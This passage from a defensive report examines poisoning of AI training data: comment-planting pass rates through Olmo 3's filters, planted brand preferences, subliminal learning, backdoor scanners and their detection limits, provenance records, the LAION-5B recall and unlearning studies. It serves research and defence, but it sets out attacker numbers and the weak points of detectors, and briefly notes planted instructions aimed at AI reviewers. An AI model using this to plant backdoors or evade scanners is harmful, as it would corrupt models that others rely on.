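Graf and colleagues estimated how much text planted in readers' comments would reach a training collection, using an analysis they call HALFLIFE. They simulated the planting on archived pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the filters behind Olmo 3's training data. The table applies their rates to a million pages.

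| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted text survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, so about 0.13% of all pages would enter the collection with planted text. Removing duplicate pages made no difference.

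To get 250 documents through, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

Most of those pages have no comments. Counting only the pages that do, about 6,300 posts would be enough, so the larger number shouldn't reassure defenders much. But the simulation leaves out some real obstacles. In the team's count of comment platforms, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Many sites also block spam in ways that an archived page doesn't show. A comment adds only a few dozen words, whereas each document in the backdoor experiment contained several hundred tokens of gibberish, so 250 comments may have less effect than 250 such documents.

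The filters removed most of the planted text, but also removed ordinary text at nearly the same rate. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates. The filters score a whole page, and a few dozen words barely change the score. One page with a planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia still scored about 300 times the required minimum. The team also had a language model revise comments repeatedly, using the filters' results as feedback, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly, which makes sense if the result depends mostly on the text around the comment.

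Filtering therefore reduces the number of hostile items much more than their share of the finished collection. An attacker can make up for the lower number by posting more. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately, for instance by removing them before the page is converted to plain text. Removing them would lose little from a news site but a lot from a forum, where the replies are often the useful part. A developer could also compare successive copies of a page and look more closely at any new comments. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. Of the pages with comments, 85% run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could protect much of the web.

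All these rates come from one openly published set of filters. Commercial developers may crawl different sites and filter them differently, so their rates could be higher or lower.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertising networks also let outsiders put text on many websites at once, but Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach training data. They examined over a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty containers, because scripts fetch the advertisements and Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run.

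The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, which does run the scripts. Three-quarters of the advertising units appeared in separate frames, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. Most was topic suggestions from Google, and the rest was stray code. The way websites deliver advertisements happens to protect training data, so a developer whose crawler saves text from inside frames would need to repeat the test. The study left out sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner places on the page, which crawlers collect like any other text.

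Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase it one paragraph at a time.

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
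| A claim that one company is better than a rival | 65.3% |

Rewriting is a strong defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string. Of 250 documents containing random characters, only about three would still contain them after rewriting. But rewriting does little against a false claim in ordinary English, and often makes the claim better written.

### What instruction tuning left behind

Planted text that reaches the collection may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on web text with planted comparisons that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then instruction-tuned the models (fine-tuned them on example conversations) with no planted text. The table shows how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did, when the comparisons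 made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The tuning examples came from general chat and safety conversations, so the effect faded without anyone trying to remove it. The effect that remained in the two largest models is small enough to be chance, since the team used only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, so it would be risky to assume that the downward trend continues.

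Before tuning, the effect followed the amount of planted text more closely than its share of the training data. The smallest model with a 0.01% dose and the 709-million-parameter model with a 0.001% dose were both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 planted tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the share differed tenfold. Perhaps ordinary web text contains too few direct comparisons of these companies to counteract the planted ones. A developer therefore can't count on a larger collection to dilute false claims about a subject that few people write about.

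### Checking claims against a vetted reference

To catch a well-written falsehood, a check has to compare the text with something known to be true. Experts could do this, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that having them screen an entire training set would be impractical and prohibitively expensive.

According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where part of the team works, Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used public training collection, using false medical text written by AI. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens.

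Benchmark questions may not touch the planted claims, so a good score is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned them. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly reports that GPT-4o scored about the same on medical benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

Alber and colleagues did catch many of the harmful answers with a knowledge graph, a database that stores vetted facts as links between terms, such as a link from a drug to the disease it treats. Software can compare the claims in a text with these links and flag those that have no match. The check had a recall of 91.9%, meaning that it flagged that share of the harmful material. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), was 85.7%:

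F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was wrong.

The team applied this check to the model's answers, where a false alarm means that one answer is withheld or a person takes an extra look. Hostile passages are much rarer in a training collection, so false alarms would be a bigger problem there. Suppose a developer has a million medical passages, ten of them planted, and a check that catches 92% of planted passages but wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It would flag about nine of the planted passages and 50,000 sound ones. Deleting everything it flagged would probably do more harm than the ten planted passages.

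A graph also contains only what its editors have entered, so a new treatment looks the same as an invented one until someone adds it. A passage can match every link in the graph and still be dangerous, for example if it gives the wrong dose of the right drug. Most subjects outside medicine and a few other fields have no comparable reference.

### AI reviewers and data that looks harmless

A language model can check a document for contradictions, strange instructions or claims that don't follow from the evidence, even on subjects that no database covers. Cost limits how much it can read. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would cost $590,000, about a fifth of the price of training its largest model. Reading 100,000 fine-tuning examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10. A developer can easily afford to review a whole fine-tuning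 set several times, but may prefer to review only the suspicious parts of a pretraining collection.

AI reviewers have blind spots that a second reviewer of the same kind is likely to share. A hostile document can also contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. Giving the reviewer no tools and letting it return only a verdict in a fixed format is safer, because a successful trick then affects only one verdict. Planted faults can test AI reviewers in the same way as human ones.

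Some harmful data contains nothing for a reviewer to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, the student sometimes took on the teacher's obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. The number lists written for "Michael", described earlier, work in a similar way.

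The effect depends on the models involved and perhaps on how they are fine-tuned. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and also showed it in a small open model from Alibaba. Other researchers reproduced it in a small open model from Google. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If this is right, the risk is lower for developers who adjust all of a model's weights. The explanation is hard to test on OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

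Subliminal learning mainly concerns data written by another model, so it gives little reason to distrust a volunteer's translation or an old web page. A developer who uses machine-written data can ask which model wrote it, since a reviewer can't tell from the text alone, and avoid output from models built on the same base model as the one being trained.

### Outlier and influence methods

A developer can also examine how a model processes each item. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, sort defences by when they act. Some remove suspicious items before training, some limit their effect during training, and others check for damage afterwards. Those used after training often need a small set of data known to be clean, which the developer may not have.

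Outlier methods look for items that differ from the rest. A perplexity filter flags text with very unpredictable words, such as a random code in the middle of a sentence. Clustering and spectral methods run each item through a model, record the model's internal activity, and search for a small group with an unusual pattern. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, point out that these methods depend on assumptions about the attack. A perplexity filter works if the attacker inserted odd tokens, but would miss a fluent comment praising Citroën. Legitimate material can also be unusual, so discarding outliers may remove poetry, rare languages and specialised science.

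Influence methods estimate how much particular training data contributed to something a model does. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without that data and compare the results. Doing this for every item would take far too much compute, so researchers approximate the result mathematically.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares an influence-based detector with outlier detectors on language models that contain backdoors. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned item above a random clean one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). With a simple trigger, both approaches exceeded 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. With a more complex trigger that depended on context, two of the outlier detectors did little better than guessing. The influence-based detector was almost perfect on that trigger,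 and it was also unaffected when training had disguised the internal activity that outlier detectors examine.

These tests used models that had already learned the backdoor. A developer who wanted to screen new data this way would first have to train a trial model on it, which is feasible for a fine-tuning set but expensive for a pretraining collection. Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when hostile documents are rare. A detector that catches 95% of 250 hostile documents in a collection of a million, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, would flag about 238 hostile documents and 10,000 clean ones. Reviewers would still find hostile documents much more often than in a random audit, because one in 43 of the flagged documents is hostile, compared with one in 4,000 of the whole collection.

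### Scanning a trained model for backdoors

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to test the model itself. This is difficult mainly because they don't know the trigger. Researchers published several scanning methods in 2026, with different requirements.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that makes use of memorisation. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and can be induced to repeat parts of them. The scanner works in three steps:

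1. It gives the model the markers that normally open a conversation and collects what the model writes.
2. It searches this output for recurring strings that might be triggers.
3. It tests each candidate for signs of a backdoor. With a real trigger in the prompt, the model attends to the trigger almost independently of the other words, and its output becomes much less varied.

The scanner works without training or any guess about what the backdoor does. It needs the model's files, so customers who can only reach a model through a company's online service can't use it. The detection rates in the table below come from AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026).

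*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only the ability to send prompts. It feeds each of the model's answers back in as the next prompt, in the hope that the model will happen to produce its own trigger.

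*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents about 800 backdoored models for comparing detection methods. The tester knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but not the trigger. In the most successful method, the tester adds each of about 24,000 candidate strings to some 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often they produce the behaviour.

| Method | Backdoors or triggers found | False alarms |
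|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparison of weights | Every backdoored model in the study | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding answers back | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds on clean models |
| Ranking candidate strings | Planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | No single rate, but many other strings also scored highly |

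These samples are small. Microsoft's 36 out of 41 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate as high as about 20%, and finding none in six is consistent with a rate as high as about 40%. The two false alarms in the comparison of weights came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which suggests that a scanner tuned on one training method may flag clean models trained another way.

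False alarms also accumulate when a tester repeats a procedure. Feeding answers back gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. At that rate, if they occur at random, a clean model has about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 rounds. Feeding answers back still found more triggers than repeating the same prompt, which succeeded in 0.83% of rounds and gave no false alarms. In one of the six models, neither method found anything.

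The ranking test is easier than a real search, because Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger in the list of candidates. Their result shows that a tester who tries the right string will often recognise it. Trying each token on such a list is feasible, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million two-token phrases. Three automatic search methods never found the trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, which is useful evidence of weak safety training but doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In one model, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger, so its first place in the ranking meant nothing. The team removed most of these decoys by also measuring how strongly each string suppresses the model's normal safety response.

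Some triggers are based on meaning rather than a specific string. One group of the *ToxScreen* models produces negative text about a certain famous person whenever that person comes up, and a search for odd tokens can't reveal this. Triggers based on meaning tend to spread to related subjects, so testing those subjects may uncover the behaviour without naming its exact target. For example, a model trained to react to phrases about Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

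Haselhorst and colleagues use this spread in their own method. They fine-tune a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely involve the hidden behaviour, so the trusted model doesn't learn it. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activity differs. For a backdoor tied to enthusiasm for Harry Potter, related prompts ranked near the top. The ranking was less informative for a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary code. The researchers had also deliberately included some subjects close to the triggers in the set of prompts. Some prompts will rank highest for any model, so someone still has to decide whether those prompts mean anything.

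They also looked for the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on, but found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model they had trained. Microsoft says its scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one component among several.

Ordinary benchmarks may offer another clue. The *ToxScreen* models' average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions' scores, but some models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. Noticing this change requires a clean version of the same model, which someone who downloads a model from a stranger often doesn't have.

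How much a tester can rely on a clean scan depends on the kind of attacker they expect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloadable models have backdoors, and a scanner finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. It flags about 9 backdoored models and 50 clean ones. Among the models that pass, about one in 800 has a backdoor, compared with one in 100 before the scan. But if the attackers designed their backdoors to evade that scanner, all ten may pass, and a clean result is then little evidence that a model is safe.

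## Keeping records and removing bad material later

Every check described so far misses some bad material, so a developer will sometimes have to find and remove an item months after accepting it. Whether they can do so depends largely on the records made when the item arrived.

### What to record at intake

Suppose a fine-tuning set holds 100,000 questions with answers, and the developer learns that one contributor wrote false answers on purpose. If every item is labeled with its contributor's ID, the developer can find and reread that person's 300 items in 25 hours, at five minutes each. Without the IDs, someone has to reread the whole set, which takes more than 8,300 hours at that rate.

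The table shows a full record for one invented item, a question and answer about the dose of a thyroid drug.

| Field | Entry | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Q-018442, now at version 2 | Identifies the exact text |
| Contributor | C-0731 | Finds everything else from the same person |
| Date received | 3 March 2026 | Narrows the search if someone took over the account later |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0, accepted on submission | Shows whether the developer may keep or republish the item |
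| Source version | Hospital drug guide, 9th edition, page 212 | Finds other items based on a faulty edition |
| Checksum | One SHA-256 code for each version | Finds exact copies in other collections |
| Reviewer | R-12, approved version 1 on 9 March | Finds other items that the same reviewer passed |
| Edits | 2 May: R-07 changed "milligrams" to "micrograms" | Shows what was wrong, and until when |
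| Training runs | F-31 on 20 March (version 1); F-34 on 11 June (version 2) | Identifies the affected models |

The last two rows show that the model from run F-31 learned a dose a thousand times too high, while the model from F-34 learned the right one. A project that overwrote the old text in May could not discover this. The record is also a reason to recheck R-12's other approvals of drug doses.

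Even an extra space changes a checksum, so a developer can add a second checksum, calculated after converting the text to lowercase and removing punctuation and extra spaces. The developer can use it to find copies with trivial differences, but neither checksum works for paraphrases.

It is easier to save one list per training run, with the checksum of every item in the order the model saw it, than to write run numbers into millions of separate records. A SHA-256 checksum takes 32 bytes, so the list for 100,000 examples takes about 3 megabytes. For a collection the size of Olmo 3's, at 1,000 tokens per document, the list would take about 190 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The order shows which checkpoint was the last one saved before the model saw a bad item, and so how much training the developer would have to repeat.

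Most web pages have no known contributor, but the developer can still record the address, the crawl date and the archive file that holds the page. For Wikipedia, the revision number is also worth keeping, since a snapshot can preserve an edit that volunteers later reverted. Contributors' real names belong in a separate, better-protected store, so that a leak of the main records doesn't expose them.

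### Datasheets and what they leave out

Most published documentation describes whole collections. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Their template, published in its final form in 2021, covers the dataset's purpose and contents, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses it suits, and who distributes and maintains it. Two related proposals from 2018 are dataset nutrition labels, which summarise a collection in a standard format, and data statements, which describe the people whose language a dataset contains and the people who annotated it.

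*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that datasheets describe data without measuring its quality. Their questions are open-ended and come with no standard for a good answer, which is one reason dataset users seldom consult datasheets. Conference checklists usually accept only "yes", "no" or "not applicable", so they can't record, for example, that people labelled half of a collection and a language model labelled the rest.

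Requirements also differ between conferences. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began requiring dataset papers to specify a licence in 2022. It added a requirement to disclose the use of language models in 2023, and one to supply machine-readable metadata in a common format in 2025. ICML and ICLR, two conferences of similar standing, did not ask for a datasheet or checklist, and neither did the main computer-vision conferences.

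The team's alternative, DataRubrics, rates a dataset paper on ten points, including the source of the data, the annotators' background and instructions, the checks on their work and whether the code is public. Whoever fills in the form must give reasons for each answer and cite the passage in the paper that supports it. A dataset can carry several labels.

The form was hard to fill in accurately. One expert rated each of 100 NeurIPS papers and a second expert reviewed the ratings. When Winata and colleagues rechecked 100 of these ratings with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors were about whether a person or a model had written the dataset's annotations, and the automatic ratings contained similar mistakes. Recording this at the time of labelling avoids having to reconstruct it from a paper later.

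DataRubrics grades what a paper reports, so an author who described checks that never took place could score well. Neither DataRubrics nor a datasheet is enough on its own to recall bad material. A datasheet might record that 400 volunteers wrote a collection, but a developer who has to remove one volunteer's work needs records of who wrote each item.

### What the law requires and what agencies advise

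The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers the main public datasets, third-party data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, along with the measures taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. For scraped material, a large company must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from them, and smaller companies can list fewer. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

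The owner of a large news site can learn from such a summary that a developer trained a model on the site. A small blog where someone planted a false comment would probably be in the unlisted 90%. Even for a listed site, the summary doesn't show which pages the developer took or when.

Article 10 of the Act goes further, but applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. These systems also need a technical file that describes the training data's provenance, and the Act names datasheets as a way to do this. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or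 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is closer to a working manual, though following it is voluntary. It advises organisations to track where data came from, verify checksums when data is stored or moved, and have trusted parties digitally sign each revision. It also recommends keeping provenance records in a signed log that people can add to but not alter. This matters after a break-in because an intruder who can change a training item can often change an ordinary record of it too.

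### The recall of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. LAION, a German non-profit, built it from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION later recalled the dataset because of illegal content, not poisoning, but the recall is unusually well documented.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote the report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), after searching the dataset for child sexual abuse material. He compared images with databases of known material, using ordinary checksums and perceptual hashes, which still match after someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. He also searched for images similar to those he had found. According to 404 Media, he identified 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated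 1,008 of them.

Stanford researchers had to triage suspected child abuse images without looking at them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that they sent matches to a US clearing house for such reports, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where possible. Other dataset recalls can use the same arrangement when the material is too sensitive for the dataset's own staff to review.

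On 19 December 2023, the day before the report's release, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking down its datasets "in an abundance of caution". It removed every collection under suspicion without waiting to find out which links were bad. LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. If that account is right, an earlier private warning would have shortened the time in which people could still download the links.

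Correcting the dataset took another eight months. LAION's (2024) announcement of the cleaned version includes a dated log of the lists it received from Thiel, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity.

| Date in 2024 | Supplier of the list | Image checksums supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Internet Watch Foundation | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
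| 26 March | Internet Watch Foundation, longer list | 2.2 million | 18, including the earlier 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Thiel's list was by far the shortest and matched the most links, because he had compiled it by searching LAION-5B itself. The three suppliers' final counts add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links. It doesn't explain the difference, though some links probably appeared on more than one list.

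The matching was possible only because LAION already had a checksum for every image. It had calculated them in 2023 to guard against the swapped pictures that Carlini and colleagues had warned about. Without the checksums, LAION would have had to download billions of images again, including the illegal ones, and many would have changed or disappeared.

LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound and thinks more than half were already dead. That is a reasonable bound only on the material its partners knew about and could match, not on everything in the dataset, because an exact checksum misses a resized copy and no list contains an image that nobody has reported. At least 1,400 of Thiel's 3,114 checksums matched nothing, perhaps because some websites had re-encoded their pictures between LAION's download and his.

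The corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, anyone could have found the addresses of illegal images by comparing the old and new lists. LAION therefore also removed links that its classifier scored as very likely to be sexual and that contained suspicious keywords. It dropped about 65 million links, or 1.1% of the dataset. The bad links are about one in 29,000 of those removed, so comparing the lists reveals very little. A stricter version drops 176 million links.

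This also made the notice to users more practical, because someone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete anything not on it, without downloading the whole dataset again or learning which links were illegal. LAION posted the notice on its website but couldn't write to everyone who had a copy, because it had no complete list of them. People who want the new version must first state their affiliation, so a future notice could reach at least those who downloaded it directly.

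### Copies that outlive a recall

Taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The Stanford researchers noted that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central body hosts it.

Datasets can stay in use after they are withdrawn. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance videos from its campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third collection of faces. Both withdrawn datasets remained available through copies and derived versions, and researchers kept publishing papers that used them. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) describes further cases and proposes a central register of withdrawn datasets, which journals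 and conferences could check before they accept a paper.

Trained models spread in the same way. After Re-LAION-5B appeared, Thiel praised the improvements but called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, until the day before the new dataset's release. The company Runway then removed it and described this as the planned retirement of unmaintained research models. Two researchers who had been asking why the model was still available wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the removal seemed to be a response to their questions. A thread on Hugging Face's user forum indicates that the site still carried a copy afterward.

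By then more than eight months had passed since LAION took down the data. A developer who publishes a model's files can stop offering them but can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded, whereas a company that runs its model only on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once.

The case also shows why cleaning the data may not be enough to correct a model. Fortune (2023) reports that researchers had previously thought image generators produced such pictures by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. If that is part of the explanation, a model retrained without the 2,236 links might still be able to produce them. The developer has to test the retrained model's output as well as confirm that the items are gone.

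### Options for a model already trained

A developer who finds that a finished model was trained on a bad item can wait to remove the item until the next model, withdraw the model, retrain it without the item, train it further on good data, or try unlearning. Unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the item, using much less computation than retraining.

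It is often sensible to leave a minor error in place, such as a single wrong date in a pretraining collection, but not a wrong drug dose in a small fine-tuning set.

Further training works best when the developer knows what the model learned from the bad material and can write examples of the correct behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did for their language-switching backdoor. A developer who knows only that some items were hostile can't write such examples, though tests that reveal a backdoor can sometimes supply the missing information.

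### Unlearning poisoned data

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a full list of the poisoned items and could use up to 10% of the computing needed for the original training. At Olmo 3's prices, that much computing would cost about $275,000.

In one experiment, an attacker tried to make an image classifier less accurate overall by altering some of its 50,000 training pictures. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new pictures after each of five repairs, each with the full 10% allowance.

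| Treatment | 750 altered pictures | 1,250 altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean pictures | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which steers a copy away from the original on the bad pictures | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the bad pictures | 10% | 10% |
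| Full retraining without the bad pictures | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten kinds of picture. Two other methods also left it worse than the attack had. Ordinary further training was the simplest method and came closest to matching full retraining.

Further training was much less effective against targeted attacks, which make the model misclassify particular pictures. It kept general accuracy high but typically left the planted mistakes in place, so a developer who checked only the overall score would think the repair had worked. Results also depended on the type of model. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on film reviews. None of the eight methods consistently matched retraining.

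The team also built a more sensitive test of unlearning. They added faint random noise to some training items, kept a copy of the noise, and measured whether the trained model still reacted to that exact pattern. A model never trained on the noisy items would not react to it. The usual test checks for unusually low error on the deleted items. Most of the methods did well on the usual test, but the noise test showed that traces remained. Buyers of an unlearning service should therefore ask which test the supplier used.

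Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned items shift a model further than the same number of ordinary items, so undoing them takes more steps than the budget allows. The shift may also lie in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. Experiments on much simpler models supported both explanations. The largest language model the researchers tested had 355 million parameters, about a ninetieth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model, so it's unclear how the methods would perform on a current commercial model.

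### When only some of the bad items are known

Developers rarely find every malicious item. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some remain. They put a small white mark on 1% of an image classifier's training pictures, 500 in all, and gave them all the same wrong label. They then ran several repair methods with only a fraction of the 500 identified as bad.

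Even complete retraining failed to remove the backdoor unless the developer had identified at least 80% of the marked pictures, because those the developer missed were enough to teach the model the backdoor again. The team found a similar pattern when it marked only 100 pictures.

In a second test, the team swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs to imitate a misunderstood labelling guide. This time, retraining helped more with each additional batch of errors the developer found. A project can therefore expect some benefit from retraining if it finds half of its careless labelling errors, but may get none if it finds half of an attacker's items.

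One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the backdoor when given only 10% of the marked pictures. It finds and shrinks weights that matter far more to the bad items than to the rest of the data. This reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by about nine percentage points, and by about three on a second dataset. It did not correct the confusion between cats and dogs, apparently because that error was spread over many weights, with no small group to shrink.

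Later work has reduced the side effects without solving the wider problem. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025) reports that success at removing poison varied widely with the attack and its setting, even when the developer knew every bad item. One method kept its accuracy after unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not after 5,000. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (April 2026) still stated that existing methods degrade rapidly when a developer has found less than 80% of the manipulated data. That statement summarises earlier work rather than a new experiment, but it suggests that no method had clearly overcome the limit by then.

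Good intake records can help more with removing bad material than a better algorithm can. Suppose an attacker used five accounts to submit 500 hostile items, and a reviewer reads a random 10% of the collection and recognises every hostile item in the sample. The reviewer finds only about 50, but these almost certainly include items from all five accounts, so the project can find the other 450 by looking up everything those accounts submitted. An attacker can defeat this by opening a new account for every item, which is harder when the project checks identities.

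### Training in separate parts

A developer can also plan for removal before training starts. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and having the models vote on every answer. With 20 equal parts, each item affects only one model. If an item turns out to be bad, the developer retrains that model without it, which takes a twentieth of the original computing. Saving checkpoints reduces this further, since the developer can restart from one saved just before the item was used.

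The advantage shrinks quickly when there are many bad items in different parts. If b items fall into the 20 parts at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^b)

| Bad items | Models to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 18.5 |
| 250 | 20 |

A developer can avoid most of this by putting everything from one contributor or website into the same part, which requires records of where each item came from. An attacker with a single account could then corrupt one model completely but would control only one vote in 20. Goel and colleagues' warning applies to this design too, because retraining one part doesn't help if enough hostile items remain in it.

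Large language models are rarely built this way because they need to learn from as much text as possible. If Olmo 3's pretraining data were divided into 20 parts, each model would train on about 295 billion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion. Each would learn less, and facts that appear on only a few pages would reach only a few of the models. Voting also works better for choosing between ten labels than for writing text. A developer combining 20 full-sized language models would have to run all of them for every token, so each answer would take about 20 times as much computation.

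Making only some of the training data removable is more practical than making all of it removable. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, adds modules to a shared model, each trained separately on one owner's data. The developer can leave out a module later without retraining the others. Completely removing the influence of a bad page in the shared model's own training data would still require retraining that model.

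## Choosing a procedure: one collection checked in four ways

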